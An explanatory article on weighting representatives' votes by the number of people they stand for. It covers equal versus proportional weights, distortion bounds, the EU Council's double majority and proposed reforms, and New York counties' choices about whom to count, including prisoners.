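# Weighting representatives' votes by the number of people they stand for

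## Representatives, weights and the result they should match

Weighted voting among representatives gives more weight to the votes of those who stand for more people. The need arises when a large population acts through a small body whose members stand for groups of unequal size. The Council of the European Union, for example, seats one minister from each member state, so Malta has as many ministers as Germany. If every member of such a body has one vote, members who stand for a minority of the people can pass a proposal that most people oppose.

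A group here is any set of people who have one person voting on their behalf. They may be the residents of a territory, the members of an organisation, or people who hold the same view. The person who votes is their representative, or their delegate if the group is a territory or an organisation. A representative's weight is the number of votes their single choice counts for. *Selecting Representative Bodies* (Revel, Boehmer and colleagues, 2023) describes a representative body as a list of weights, one for each person in the population, and anyone whose weight is above zero is a member.

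The decision rule needs one more number, the quota, which is the total weight a proposal needs in order to pass. Write w₁, w₂, …, wₘ for the weights of m representatives, and let y be 1 for a representative who votes yes and 0 for one who votes no. The proposal passes if

w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₘyₘ ≥ q

where q is the quota. Under simple majority rule q is anything just above half of the total weight. Multiplying all the weights and the quota by the same number changes nothing, so weights can be shares, percentages or plain headcounts.

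Equal voting gives every representative a weight of 1. Proportional weighting gives each representative a weight equal to the share of all people they stand for. The usual standard for judging both is the direct vote, the result if every person voted on the question.

### Five groups, two results

Suppose 100 people are divided into five groups. The members of each group agree with one another and share one representative, who votes as they wish. Groups A and B oppose a proposal, and groups C, D and E support it.

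| Group | People | Position | Weight under equal votes | Proportional weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | no | 1 | 45 |
| B | 25 | no | 1 | 25 |
| C | 12 | yes | 1 | 12 |
| D | 10 | yes | 1 | 10 |
| E | 8 | yes | 1 | 8 |
| **Total yes** | **30** | | **3** | **30** |
| **Total no** | **70** | | **2** | **70** |

With equal votes the proposal passes 3 to 2. With proportional weights it fails 70 to 30, the same result as the direct vote. The first outcome is an inversion, a decision by representatives that goes against the majority of the people they represent. It happens because equal votes give people in smaller groups more influence. Each of the 8 people in group E has an eighth of a vote, while each of the 45 people in group A has one forty-fifth, so a member of E counts for more than five times as much as a member of A.

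Proportional weights always match the direct vote if the headcounts are correct and the people within each group agree. If all 45 people in A vote no, they add 45 to the "no" side of a direct vote, and their representative adds the same 45 to the "no" side of the weighted one. The same is true of every other group, so the totals match whichever groups say yes. If people in a group disagree and their representative casts the group's whole weight one way, the minority is counted on the side it opposes, and even proportional weights can then produce an inversion.

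The comparison must also use the same quota for the representatives and the people. Suppose A and E vote yes and the others vote no. The proposal has 53 of 100 votes, which is enough for a simple majority but too few for a two-thirds rule, both among the representatives and among the people. Comparing a two-thirds vote of representatives with a simple majority of the people would test the quota and the weights at the same time.

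### Three kinds of representative set

Whether giving representatives equal votes is a mistake depends on how they became representatives. People use the word "representative" for at least three different arrangements.

In a random committee, the principle behind citizens' assemblies, a lottery picks ordinary people to deliberate on a policy question. If the lottery picks k people from a population of n and everyone is equally likely to be picked, each person's chance is k/n. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) points out that a group with x percent of the population then gets x percent of the seats on average over many draws.

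Suppose a lottery fills 20 seats from the 100 people in the example. On average, group A gets 9 seats, B 5, C 2.4, D 2 and E 1.6. These numbers are already proportional to the sizes of the groups, so each member stands for five people on average, whichever group he or she comes from. Equal votes therefore suit a random committee, and giving the members from A extra weight would count A's size twice.

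That argument holds in expectation, but a single draw can be unrepresentative. In the example, about 16 percent of draws for a 20-seat committee contain nobody from group E. The wrong decision is less likely, since fewer than one draw in a hundred gives supporters of the proposal a majority of the 20 seats. The risk is much higher for a smaller committee. One with only five seats, drawn in the same way, would pass the proposal in about 16 percent of draws. That is still far better than having five representatives who each cast one vote for their group, because they pass it every time.

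Real lotteries fall short of this ideal, mostly because people decline to serve. In the usual procedure, described in *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), organisers invite a large random sample, those willing to serve form a pool, and an algorithm picks the panel from that pool. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that different groups accept at very different rates, so a plain lottery among the volunteers would give a panel far from representative. Organisers therefore set target numbers of seats for particular groups, and recent algorithms make the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as those targets allow.

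Giving every volunteer an equal chance of selection does not give everyone in the population an equal chance. The targets also protect only the groups that the organisers named. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) gives the example of a panel with the right shares of women and of young people that may still have too few young women. Equal votes remain the natural choice for a panel chosen this way, but the case for them depends on how well the members were selected.

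A second arrangement is a set of people chosen so that every view is present, such as one person from each of the groups A to E. Each of the five is representative in the sense that some people hold that view, regardless of how many. Revel and colleagues' "diversity" condition requires only that a candidate who can expect any share of the votes has some weight in the body. Their separate "proportionality" condition compares the size of that weight with the size of the share. The five representatives with equal votes satisfy the first condition but fail the second badly.

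Chamberlin and Courant (1983), in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, argued that proportional representation is distinguished by its concern for the representativeness of deliberations as well as of decisions. This is a good reason to want a set of this kind, since a discussion gains from hearing the view of group E whether 8 people hold it or 45, although the number matters when votes are counted.

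Under the method that Chamberlin and Courant proposed for choosing a committee, members can stand for very different numbers of people. Each voter ranks the candidates and judges a committee by their favourite member, and the committee that gives voters the most total satisfaction wins. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, gives an example with ten voters and six seats. Five voters rank the same candidate first, and each of the other five has a different favourite. The best committee consists of all six favourites, so one member stands for five people and the other five stand for one each.

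These six members each vote on a proposal as their supporters would wish. If the popular member and one other vote no, six of the ten voters are against the proposal, but it passes by four votes to two.

Chamberlin and Courant suggested addressing this problem with weighted voting, which would give the popular member as much weight as the other five together. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2013), in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation is Easy in Practice*, recommend the same for a parliament elected by this method, with each member's weight equal to the number of voters matched to that member. A proxy is a representative whom a person chooses, or whom a rule assigns because their views are closest to that person's. By the same reasoning, a proxy's natural weight is the number of people they represent.

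In 1995 the political scientist Burt Monroe instead proposed matching every member with about the same number of voters, so that equal votes become reasonable again. Some voters then get a member they like less. With ten voters and six seats, no member may stand for more than two people, so at least three of the popular candidate's five supporters must accept somebody else.

In the third arrangement, each territory has one delegate. Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth (2025) call this a two-tier voting system in *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*. The people of each territory form a majority for or against a proposal, and their delegate takes that position to a central council. The delegate casts a block vote, putting the territory's whole weight on one side even if its people split 51 to 49.

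A country can often adjust the sizes of its own districts. The United States draws districts of nearly equal population for its House of Representatives and gives each member one vote. France and Luxembourg can't redraw their borders to equalize their populations, so any correction for size has to come through the weights.

Existing weights often correct only partly for differences in population. In the US Electoral College, which elects the president, each state has two votes plus a number roughly proportional to its population, and nearly all states cast their votes as a block. According to *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012), California had about 11.9 percent of the US population and 10.2 percent of the votes, while Wyoming had 0.2 percent of the population and 0.6 percent of the votes.

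### Which result is the right one?

Calling the 3 to 2 result an error assumes that the representatives should reproduce the result of the direct vote. There are good reasons for this assumption. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* connects "one person, one vote" with a principle that social choice theorists call anonymity: a decision should depend on how many votes each option receives, not on who cast them.

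Giving unequal groups equal votes breaks this principle. If 30 supporters make up groups C, D and E, they win the vote. If instead 20 supporters are in A and 10 are in B, they are a minority in both groups, so all five representatives vote no.

Ballesteros and colleagues take the direct vote as their standard and turn it into a quantity to minimise, the "democracy deficit", an idea they trace to Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover. Let S be the margin in a direct vote, that is, the number of people in favour minus the number against. Let C be the corresponding margin in the council, with each delegate's weight counted as positive for yes and negative for no. The deficit is the average value of

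(S − C)²

over all the questions that might come up, given some model of how people vote. In the five-group example S is 30 − 70, or −40. Proportional weights of 45, 25, 12, 10 and 8 also give −40, so the gap is zero. Equal weights of 20 each, which add up to the same 100, give 60 − 40, or +20. The gap is 60, and its square is 3,600. This measure looks at margins as well as winners, so weights that pick the right side every time can still have a deficit above zero.

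A direct vote ignores how much people care, which is a well-known limitation. An alternative standard, total welfare, accounts for this by adding up everyone's gains and losses. If each of the 30 supporters in the example would gain three units from the proposal and each of the 70 opponents would lose one, the total gain would be 90 and the total loss 70. By this standard the proposal should pass, and proportional weights give the wrong answer. The two standards agree if everyone has the same amount at stake.

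Another standard, which leads to different weights, is equal influence, meaning that each person's vote has the same chance of changing the final outcome. Ballesteros and colleagues credit Lionel Penrose with the result that weights proportional to the square root of each group's size equalise influence when people vote independently. Square-root weights also reject the proposal in the example, by about 11.7 to 9.5, but people in the example always agree with the rest of their group, so they don't vote independently. Influence depends on voting power, which is how often a vote decides the result, and voting power can differ considerably from weight.

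The remaining standard is equality of groups. If the members of a council are sovereign states, or communities that joined on condition of equal standing, one can hold that each should count once whatever its population, and then the 3 to 2 result is correct. Equal weights can also follow from a concern for individuals. *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives* (2007) compares two ideals for the case in which people in the same group have identical interests, as they do in groups A to E. Maximising total welfare then requires proportional weights, while a welfare-based egalitarian ideal requires equal ones. A plausible reason is that people who share all their delegate's interests benefit from the council's decisions exactly as much as the delegate does, so equal weights give a person in E the same prospects as a person in A.

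## What equal votes do when groups are unequal

Equal votes can produce an inversion only if the groups differ enough in size. A simple test is the smallest winning population, the smallest share of people whose representatives can pass a proposal. We can calculate it by adding up the groups' members, starting with the smallest group, until there are enough representatives for a majority, then dividing by the total membership of all groups.

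In the five-group example, a majority is three representatives. The three smallest groups have 12, 10 and 8 people, so the smallest winning population is 30 percent. If the groups had 20 people each, it would be 60 percent, the highest possible share for five groups, because the smallest three never contain more than three fifths of the people. For any odd number d of groups, the limit is (d + 1)/(2d), which approaches one half as d grows. So in a large assembly, even small differences in group size can push the smallest winning population below 50 percent.

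A figure above 50 percent rules out an inversion as long as the people in each group agree. Below 50 percent an inversion is possible, but you can't tell from the figure how often to expect one, because that depends on which groups tend to agree. Five representatives can vote yes or no in 32 ways, and in the example 8 of the 32 are inversions. In each of the eight, group A votes with exactly one other group, and the two have most of the people but only two votes. If all 32 patterns were equally likely, equal votes would go against the majority a quarter of the time.

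A set of representatives with one person for every view is especially prone to this problem, because each view gets one seat however few people hold it. Covering more views can make the vote reflect the population less accurately. Suppose 60 percent of people hold one view and ten other views have 4 percent each. With one representative per view, there are 11 in total, and six of them are a majority even if they stand for only 24 percent of the people.

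The result also depends on how finely the organisers divide opinion. Groups C, D and E all support the proposal, perhaps for slightly different reasons. If the organisers give them a single representative to share, the proposal fails by two votes to one. If they keep the three separate but split group A into two camps that both oppose the proposal, the vote is a 3–3 tie. Nobody has changed their mind in either case. With proportional weights, the vote is 70 to 30 against the proposal however the organisers divide the groups.

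### How much welfare equal votes can cost

The smallest winning population measures how many people can be on the losing side of a vote, but not how much they lose. Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019), in *The distortion of distributed voting*, worked out the possible loss for elections held in districts. In their model, each voter divides one unit of value among the options. A voter who cares about only one option gives it 1, and a voter who values two options equally and no others gives each 0.5. Each district picks one option, and the option picked by the most districts wins. An option's welfare is the total value all voters give it.

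Their measure of loss, distortion, is the worst-case value of

(welfare of the best option) / (welfare of the winning option)

over every set of values the voters might have. A distortion of 1 means that the best option always wins. A distortion of 6 means that in some case the best option would have given people six times as much value as the winner.

The simplest results are for range voting, in which each district picks the option with the highest total value among its own voters. With one district for everybody, range voting always picks the best option and has a distortion of 1. Any distortion above 1 therefore comes from dividing the voters into districts. For c options, d districts and n voters, the upper bounds are:

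- 1 + cd/2 if the districts are the same size
- 1 + (c/2) × ((n + largest district)/(smallest district) − 1) if they differ in size but have equal votes

For two options and five districts of 20 people, the first bound is 1 + 5 = 6. For the five groups in the example, the second bound is 1 + (145/8 − 1) = 18.125, about three times as high.

With only two options, these numbers are upper bounds that no election reaches. They come from a worst case in which every district has a different winner and a tie-break selects the option that won the smallest district. That case requires more options than districts. With two options and five districts, the overall winner must win at least three districts.

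The exact worst case for two options follows from the smallest winning population. Call that share s. The winning option has at least half of the value in every district it carries, and those districts contain at least a share s of the voters. It therefore has at least s/2 of all the value, which leaves at most 1 − s/2 for the other option. The distortion is

(1 − s/2) / (s/2) = 2/s − 1

The distortion is 2.33 for five equal districts, where s is 0.6, and 5.67 for groups A to E, where s is 0.3. An election comes close to these distortions if voters in the winning districts are almost indifferent while everyone else cares only about the losing option.

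Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues also give a bound for "unrestricted" districts, which may have any sizes and any weights. For two options and groups A to E it is 24, compared with 18.125 for equal votes. The higher bound doesn't show that proportional weighting makes things worse, because the case that reaches 24 gives the smallest district more weight than all the others combined, so that the 8 people in group E decide everything. Under proportional weights, any winning side stands for more than half of the people, so with two options the distortion is always below 3. In the example the smallest winning side is A and E, with 53 people, which makes the distortion 2.77, less than half the figure for equal votes.

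Real districts seldom measure how strongly voters feel. Under plurality voting, in which each voter names only a favourite, the bounds of 6 and 18.125 rise to 16 and 43.125. These too are upper limits when there are only two options.

To test cases other than the worst one, the researchers used a public collection of joke ratings by about 70,000 people. The options were the eight jokes with the most ratings. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew 100 people who had rated all eight, rescaled each person's ratings to add up to 1, and split the people into districts. When the split was random, the harm was small. Compared with a single district, five districts raised the average distortion of plurality voting by 3.71 percent, and 25 districts by 6.44 percent.

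The researchers then tried 100 random splits for each set of voters and kept the worst. With five districts and equal votes, the average distortion of range voting rose from 1 to 4.60. It was 5.14 with weighted votes, which was no better. When there are eight options, one can win without a majority of the weight, so a single heavy district can strongly affect the result. Because both figures come from the worst of 100 splits, they are a poor guide to how weighting performs on an ordinary split.

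The gap between the random splits and the worst ones matters more for unequal groups. People in a random district have no more in common with each other than with anyone else, so most districts resemble the whole population. Groups whose members share a view or a territory differ much more from one another, so the small average loss in the random splits is no reason to expect a small loss with these groups.

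### Assemblies with one vote per state

Equal or nearly equal votes are common in practice. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) name several bodies whose voting weights are equal or rise only slowly with group size, including the African Union's Assembly, Canada's Senate, the European Central Bank's Governing Council and many university senates.

The Council of the European Union is convenient to measure because it publishes official populations for use in its votes. It decides some questions by simple majority, with one vote for each of the 27 states. The table applies the smallest-winning-population test to the 2026 figures in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025), as if only the number of states counted.

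| States needed | Share of EU population in the smallest states that reach that number |
|---|---|
| 14 (simple majority) | 11.6% |
| 15 (55 percent of states) | 13.7% |
| 20 (72 percent of states) | 25.8% |
| 23 | 42.3% |
| 24 | 53.2% |

Under a simple majority rule, delegates representing 52 million people can outvote delegates representing 400 million. For this split, the two-option formula gives a worst-case distortion of about 16. Raising the quota reduces the problem only slowly. The Council would have to require 24 of 27 votes to ensure that the winning states always contained a majority of the people, and any four states could then block a decision.

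The United Nations General Assembly also gives each member one vote. Germany has 83.5 million people and Malta 574,000, so a person in Malta counts for about 145 times as much as a person in Germany. The US Senate has two members from every state, so a Wyoming resident has roughly 60 times as much weight there as a Californian, based on Kurz and colleagues' rounded population shares. That gap is far wider than in the Electoral College.

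### The case for counting each group once

Nobody designed these assemblies to reproduce a direct vote, and their defenders don't regard the difference as a mistake. Some groups existed before the body that now decides for them and joined it by agreement, as states do when they sign a treaty. Without that agreement there would have been no common decision, so a direct vote of all their people is not the obvious standard. Malta has 0.13 percent of the EU's population, and with only 0.13 percent of the votes it would have little reason to let the other members decide for it. Such a member may join only if it gets equal votes, or at least more votes than its share of the population.

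This argument covers only groups that could have stayed out. It doesn't apply to a panel whose organisers sorted people by opinion, because group E in the example never agreed to join. Even for states, it supports a veto better than majority rule, because a member with one vote in 27 can still be outvoted. Large members also had to agree to join, and they can ask for votes in proportion to their populations as a condition of joining.

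Another argument for equal votes is that small groups need protection. Larger regions may repeatedly outvote a region with its own language or main industry. Equal votes help such a region block proposals, but they also help small groups pass them, which isn't protection. Groups C, D and E may need a way to stop A and B from harming them, but they don't need the power to impose proposals on A and B, who have 70 percent of the people. A rule that requires the support of both most groups and most people would let C, D and E block proposals together without letting them pass proposals on their own.

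Equal votes also protect only those minorities that form a majority in some group. If a minority makes up 30 percent of every group, no delegate who follows the local majority will vote for it. A linguistic minority concentrated in one small state gains from equal votes, but it would gain nothing if it were spread evenly across all the states.

The remaining argument for equal votes is sovereign equality, the principle of international law that states have the same legal standing whatever their size. The United Nations Charter makes it the basis of the organisation, and one vote per member is a natural way to express it. The principle is most convincing for decisions about the states themselves, such as how they run their meetings. It is weaker for decisions on product standards or taxes, because these affect individuals, and Germany has 145 times as many people as Malta.

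The main objection to equal votes is that they let a few people bind many. When the Council decides by simple majority, states with 11.6 percent of the population could outvote the rest. This extreme case is unlikely, as defenders of equal votes can point out, because all 14 of the smallest states would have to vote together against all 13 of the largest. Ireland and Bulgaria, for example, have little reason to vote the same way just because both are in the smaller half. But a larger minority of the population could outvote the majority with much less agreement among small states, and rarity doesn't justify such a result when it happens.

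A better answer is to restrict what equal votes can decide. According to the Council of the EU's *Voting system*, simple majority applies mainly to procedural decisions. Most resolutions of the UN General Assembly are recommendations, which members are free to ignore. Neither answer applies to a body that makes binding law for individuals, and there equal votes on their own are hard to defend. The EU counts both states and people when it votes on most of its laws.

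### The double majority in the EU Council

The Council adopts about 80 percent of EU legislation by qualified majority, also known as the double majority. As the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* explains, a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, must meet two conditions:

- at least 55 percent of the member states vote in favour, which is now 15 of 27
- those states contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population

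A proposal also passes if fewer than four states vote against it, whatever their population, so three large states can't block it by themselves. An abstention counts as a vote against. If the proposal doesn't come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the threshold for states rises to 72 percent, or 20 of 27, while the threshold for population stays at 65 percent.

The rule took effect in November 2014, replacing a system in use since 1957 that gave each state a fixed number of weighted votes. *New method of calculating a qualified majority in the Council*, from Germany's statistical office, Destatis, gives two reasons for the change: to make decisions easier and to strengthen democratic legitimacy in line with "one citizen - one vote". Just before the change, Germany had about 8.2 percent of the votes and 15.9 percent of the population, according to Kurz and colleagues. Under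 the new rule, Germany counts for its full population in one condition and as one state in the other.

The population condition prevents the kind of inversion that equal votes allow. The 15 smallest states meet the first condition but fail the second, because they have only 13.7 percent of the people. If four or more states vote against a proposal, the states in favour must have at least 65 percent of the people. Under the exception for fewer opponents, the smallest population that can pass a proposal is 53.2 percent, when Germany, France and Italy vote against and the other 24 states vote in favour. The five-group proposal would also fail under these thresholds, since the three groups that support it have only 30 percent of the people.

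The states condition, by contrast, lets a small part of the population block a proposal. If the 13 smallest states vote against, only 14 remain in favour, one too few. Those 13 states have 9.6 percent of the population, so a proposal can fail even when states with the other 90.4 percent support it. The double majority thus protects small groups without letting them impose their proposals on the rest. The drawback is that existing law stays in place more often, because changing it requires the support of both most states and a large majority of the population.

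Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, quantified this drawback. The 27 states can divide into supporters and opponents in about 134 million ways. Using 2023 populations, Petróczy and Csató found that 13.2 percent of these combinations pass a proposal. With equal votes and a simple majority, exactly half would. The calculation treats every combination as equally likely, but they think states' preferences are similar, so it doesn't predict how many proposals will pass. It is more useful for comparing voting rules.

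### Proposals to change the rule

In September 2023 a Franco-German working group proposed setting both thresholds at 60 percent, which would raise the states threshold by five points and lower the population threshold by five. Approval would then require 17 of the 27 states instead of 15. Petróczy and Csató found that the stricter states condition outweighs the looser population condition. Small countries would gain a great deal of voting power, and the share of combinations that pass would fall from 13.2 to 8.4 percent. The working group had not examined these effects.

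Petróczy and Csató also looked for thresholds that would let more combinations pass without changing any state's voting power by much. Their two best candidates lower both thresholds, so the effects on large and small states partly cancel out. The table compares them with the present rule and the Franco-German proposal. The blocking column gives the share of the 2026 population living in the fewest small states that can stop a proposal.

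| Rule | People needed | States needed | Smallest population that can block | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rule | 65% | 15 | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| Franco-German proposal | 60% | 17 | 6.8% | 8.4% |
| First alternative | 61% | 14 | 11.6% | 20.8% |
| Second alternative | 57% | 13 | 13.7% | 30.1% |

Spain would lose the most under the first alternative, about 2 percent of its present voting power, and Germany would lose the most under the second, 3.2 percent. These losses are small compared with the large gain in the Council's ability to act. Agreement would still be difficult, because any rule that lets more combinations of countries pass a proposal than the present rule does reduces the voting power of either most countries or countries that together hold most of the population.

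The European Parliament has favoured a change that would help smaller states. In a debate at the European Parliament (2023), a supporter of its treaty proposals said that a qualified majority of two thirds of the states with 50 percent of the population would dramatically improve the position of small and medium-sized members. A proposal would then need 18 of the 27 states, so the ten smallest could block it with 5.6 percent of the population between them. The change would loosen the population requirement, which protects most people from a small minority, and tighten the requirement on the number of states, which protects small states.

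The European Parliament's *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* (2025), a resolution on preparing the EU for new members, calls for redefining qualified majority to improve the balance between larger and smaller countries and keep higher thresholds for the most important decisions. It gives no new percentages but refers back to the 2023 proposals. Members adopted it in October 2025 by 310 votes to 277, with 53 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) replied that this would require a change to the EU treaties, which every member state would have to ratify.

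New members would change how much power each country has even if the percentages stayed the same. With a 28th state, 55 percent would mean 16 states instead of 15. Petróczy and Csató cite the mathematician Werner Kirsch's finding that this would give small countries more power and large ones less.

The proposals of 2026 mostly concern where the double majority applies. Some subjects, including foreign policy and taxation, still require unanimity, the strongest form of equality between states, since Malta can stop a decision as easily as Germany can. In September, Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* reported on a letter in which 11 governments asked for more use of qualified majority in foreign policy. They included Luxembourg, the second-smallest member, as well as Germany and France, so size alone doesn't determine which side a state takes. But *Does EU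 enlargement require voting reform?*, from the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, finds that much of the resistance to giving up unanimity comes from smaller states that fear losing influence.

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed using unanimity less as the EU prepares for 30 or more members. Teraz.sk's *Eurokomisia navrhuje častejšie hlasovanie kvalifikovanou väčšinou* (2026) reports that the plan would extend qualified majority voting to interim decisions in membership talks, such as opening a new group of negotiating topics. A single state can now hold up a candidate at each of these steps. EU diplomats told Euronews that national governments were unlikely to agree (*EU Commission throws down the gauntlet on reforming the bloc*, 2026).

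## Counting the people each representative stands for

Proportional weights match the direct vote only if the headcounts behind them are correct. Producing a headcount requires deciding which people to count and how to link each of them to a representative.

### Whom to count

Some counties in New York State weight their legislators' votes by population, so they must first decide whom to count. Benjamin, Wice and Simons (2022) counted 16 county boards of supervisors and 40 county legislatures in the state, some with single-member districts and others with weighted votes. Weighting lets a county give every town a seat and still decide in proportion to population. Under the state's Municipal Home Rule Law, in FindLaw's text as of January 2024, "population" can mean residents, citizens or registered voters. A fourth option, common in proposals for parliaments, is to count only the people who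 voted.

Suppose that groups A to E are now towns with 10,000 residents in total, and that A has many children, many immigrants and low turnout. The percentages are the weights that each count would give.

| Town | Residents | Citizens | Registered voters | People who voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 (45.0%) | 3,300 (39.3%) | 2,000 (35.7%) | 900 (28.1%) |
| B | 2,500 (25.0%) | 2,300 (27.4%) | 1,600 (28.6%) | 1,000 (31.3%) |
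| C | 1,200 (12.0%) | 1,100 (13.1%) | 800 (14.3%) | 500 (15.6%) |
| D | 1,000 (10.0%) | 950 (11.3%) | 700 (12.5%) | 450 (14.1%) |
| E | 800 (8.0%) | 750 (8.9%) | 500 (8.9%) | 350 (10.9%) |
| **A and E together** | **53.0%** | **48.2%** | **44.6%** | **39.1%** |

If A and E vote yes and the other towns vote no, the proposal passes when votes are weighted by number of residents and fails under the other three counts.

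The case for counting residents is that a county's taxes and rules affect everyone who lives there, including children and noncitizens. But voters then have unequal influence. In A, 900 people choose who casts 45 percent of the votes, while in B, 1,000 people choose who casts 25 percent. Counting registered voters or people who voted narrows that gap, but a town then loses weight when its people don't register or vote, even though the county's decisions still bind them. Counting citizens suits those who think representation belongs to members of the political community, whether or not they vote.

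The choice of whom to count also determines which direct vote the weighted result can match. Weighting by turnout can reproduce a direct vote among the people who voted. Weighting by number of residents represents a vote that also includes children and noncitizens, on the assumption that they would side with their town's representative.

New York may soon settle the matter for its local governments. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the municipal home rule law* (2025) would strike out citizens and registered voters, leaving only residents. Citizen Portal's *Assembly clarifies 'population' means residents for local redistricting* (2026), an AI-written summary of a debate, reports that the Assembly passed such a bill in May 2026. The sponsor said it reflected existing case law, and opponents accused the sponsors of a political motive.

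In September 2026 the federal government proposed a change in the opposite direction, which would leave undocumented and temporary immigrants out of the census, according to Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026). In the proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the Census Bureau argues that "usual residence" includes an element of allegiance. Critics point to the constitutional requirement to count the "whole number of persons in each State". CityLand's *NY Elections, Census and Redistricting Update 08/17/26* (2026) described a leaked draft that would also have excluded many lawful residents, potentially including foreign students and holders of skilled-worker visas.

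Public comments on the proposal closed on 2 November. Kermis and Shawber (2026), in *Why the 2030 Census May Not Live Up to the Previous Decennial*, object that it would test where a person had lawfully spent the most days between 3 January and 1 April. Besides Congress, the proposal could affect a county that weights votes by residents, because New York's law requires an official enumeration of all residents, usually the census.

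### From headcounts to votes

The simplest method is to give each representative one vote per resident. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Calculating the impact on weighted voting systems* explains that some counties use smaller numbers. In its imaginary county of seven towns, dividing the populations by 100 gives a town of 2,409 people 24 votes and a town of 713 people 7 votes.

Rounding is harmless in that example, since any set of towns with most of the people also has most of the 111 votes. But rounding to the nearest thousand would give Appleton, Boyton and Charlietown only 5 of the 10 votes between them, so they could not pass anything together even though they have 53 percent of the people. Coarser scales therefore need checking. Crisafulli (2024) reported that Delaware County proposed reducing its total from 4,799 votes to 200.

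Other counties depart slightly from strict proportion so that each town's chance of deciding a vote better matches its population. Bishop, Bezila and Mukherjee tested about a thousand combinations of weights for Livingston County and chose one set for simple-majority votes and another for two-thirds votes (*Livingston County Weighted Voting*, 2022). The county adopted both sets for the decade.

### The dispute over prisoners

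The US census counts prisoners where they are held, so a town with a prison gets votes for people who mostly come from elsewhere. If prisoners make up a share p of a town's count, each of its other residents has 1/(1 − p) times the influence they would have if the county left the prisoners out. Michael Hill of the Associated Press reported in 2007 that prisoners made up 62 percent of the count in Groveland, in Livingston County. Each of the town's other residents therefore had about 2.6 times as much say as a person elsewhere in the county. Groveland's supervisor, who also chaired the county board, said the system worked fine.

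Groveland was an extreme case. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Size of vote dilution and type of government in New York Counties* gives figures for other New York counties with weighted voting, including 24 percent for Madison, 14 percent for Chenango and 4.1 percent for Saratoga. *Phantom constituents in the Empire State* (Wagner, Rudy and colleagues, 2007) found that most of the state's rural counties with large prisons had already stopped counting prisoners for this purpose.

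The main argument for counting prisoners at the prison is cost. The Census Bureau (2006) concluded that using home addresses would raise costs for the census and for the prisons that had to supply the data. Another argument is consistency, since the census also has to place students and hospital patients, and one could say that everyone should be counted where they are living. But prisoners can't choose to take part in the life of the surrounding town, as students usually can. The cost argument is about who should do the work, and it has weakened since states began doing it themselves.

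A 2010 New York law counts state prisoners at their last home address when the state draws legislative districts. Prison Legal News' *New York Court Upholds Law* reports that a court dismissed a challenge to it, brought mainly by Republican state senators, in December 2011. For local governments, the Municipal Home Rule Law provides that nobody gains or loses a residence by being in a state prison. This rule applies to Livingston, where Bishop and colleagues adjusted the town populations for prisoners before setting the weights. The rule covers only state prisons, so federal prisons and county jails can still distort a count.

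A county can correct its count by leaving prisoners out or by counting them in their home towns. For a prisoner from another county, both methods have the same effect on the county's weights. The second method requires prisoners' home addresses. Eleven states used it after the 2020 census, according to *Census Peculiarities in Incarcerated Populations*, a project page that also found discrepancies between prison departments' figures and the census.

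The national practice has not changed despite heavy pressure. The Census Bureau's *Final 2020 Census Residence Criteria and Residence Situations* records that 77,887 of the 77,995 comments it received on its rules for 2020 were about prisoners. *An end to prison gerrymandering?* (Kajstura, 2026) reported in April that the Bureau would again leave the problem to states and local governments in 2030. *Where People Call Home Should Count* (Reiter, 2026) describes a campaign, centred on Senate Bill 537, to change Michigan's practice before 2030.

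### Linking people to representatives

Residence is the easiest link to record between a person and a representative. It places each person in one group and includes people who don't vote, but it links many people to a representative they voted against.

Another method links people to the candidate they voted for. Major and Preminger (2023) propose this for the British parliament in *Democratising Democracy* and call it votes-weighted representation. They cite earlier proposals by Gordon Tullock (1967, 1992) and Dan Alger (2006), and agree with both that members of an assembly need not have equal votes.

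Under their plan, about 110 constituencies would elect six members each. Voters rank the candidates. The candidate with the fewest votes drops out and those votes move to the voters' next choices, until six candidates remain. Each winner's vote in parliament then has a weight equal to their final vote total. If parliament counts in thousands, a member with 85,361 votes has a weight of 85 and a member with 5,703 has a weight of 6.

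In one example, seven candidates get 23, 22, 18, 15, 10, 7 and 5 percent of the votes. Only the last candidate drops out, so 95 percent of voters elect their first choice.

Because weights follow votes, constituencies can differ in population, and moving a boundary mostly shifts votes between members of the same party. However, people who don't vote add nothing to anyone's weight, and a ballot that ranks only eliminated candidates is not counted unless a further rule assigns it.

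A third method lets people choose any legislator, wherever they live. Major and Preminger propose adding this later as a second vote, which people could split among several members, change at any time and direct differently on each issue. People could also cast it themselves. Until a voter acts, the second vote would go to the members for the voter's constituency in proportion to the votes each received. This default would restore some weight to places with low turnout. It would also give some people a representative they never picked, which Revel and colleagues call virtual representation.

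If people may pass on votes they have received, as in liquid democracy, the count must follow each chain of delegation to the person who finally votes. Major and Preminger would discourage passing votes on because long chains are hard to check and can end with someone whose views the original voter doesn't share.

The last method matches people to representatives by their answers, so the people represented don't have to choose anyone. Organisers ask everyone, or a random sample, the same questions that the representatives answered. They then assign each person to the representative whose answers are closest, for example the one with the fewest disagreements. This can give weights to a panel that nobody elected, such as a set of people chosen to cover every view, but it doesn't show whether those weights improve decisions.

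### Splitting ties

When people answer a short list of yes-or-no questions, many will be equally close to two or more representatives. The fair rule is to split each person's one unit equally among the closest. If person i has kᵢ closest representatives, each of those gets 1/kᵢ from that person and all others get nothing. The weight of representative j is then

wⱼ = sum of 1/kᵢ over every person i who has j among their closest

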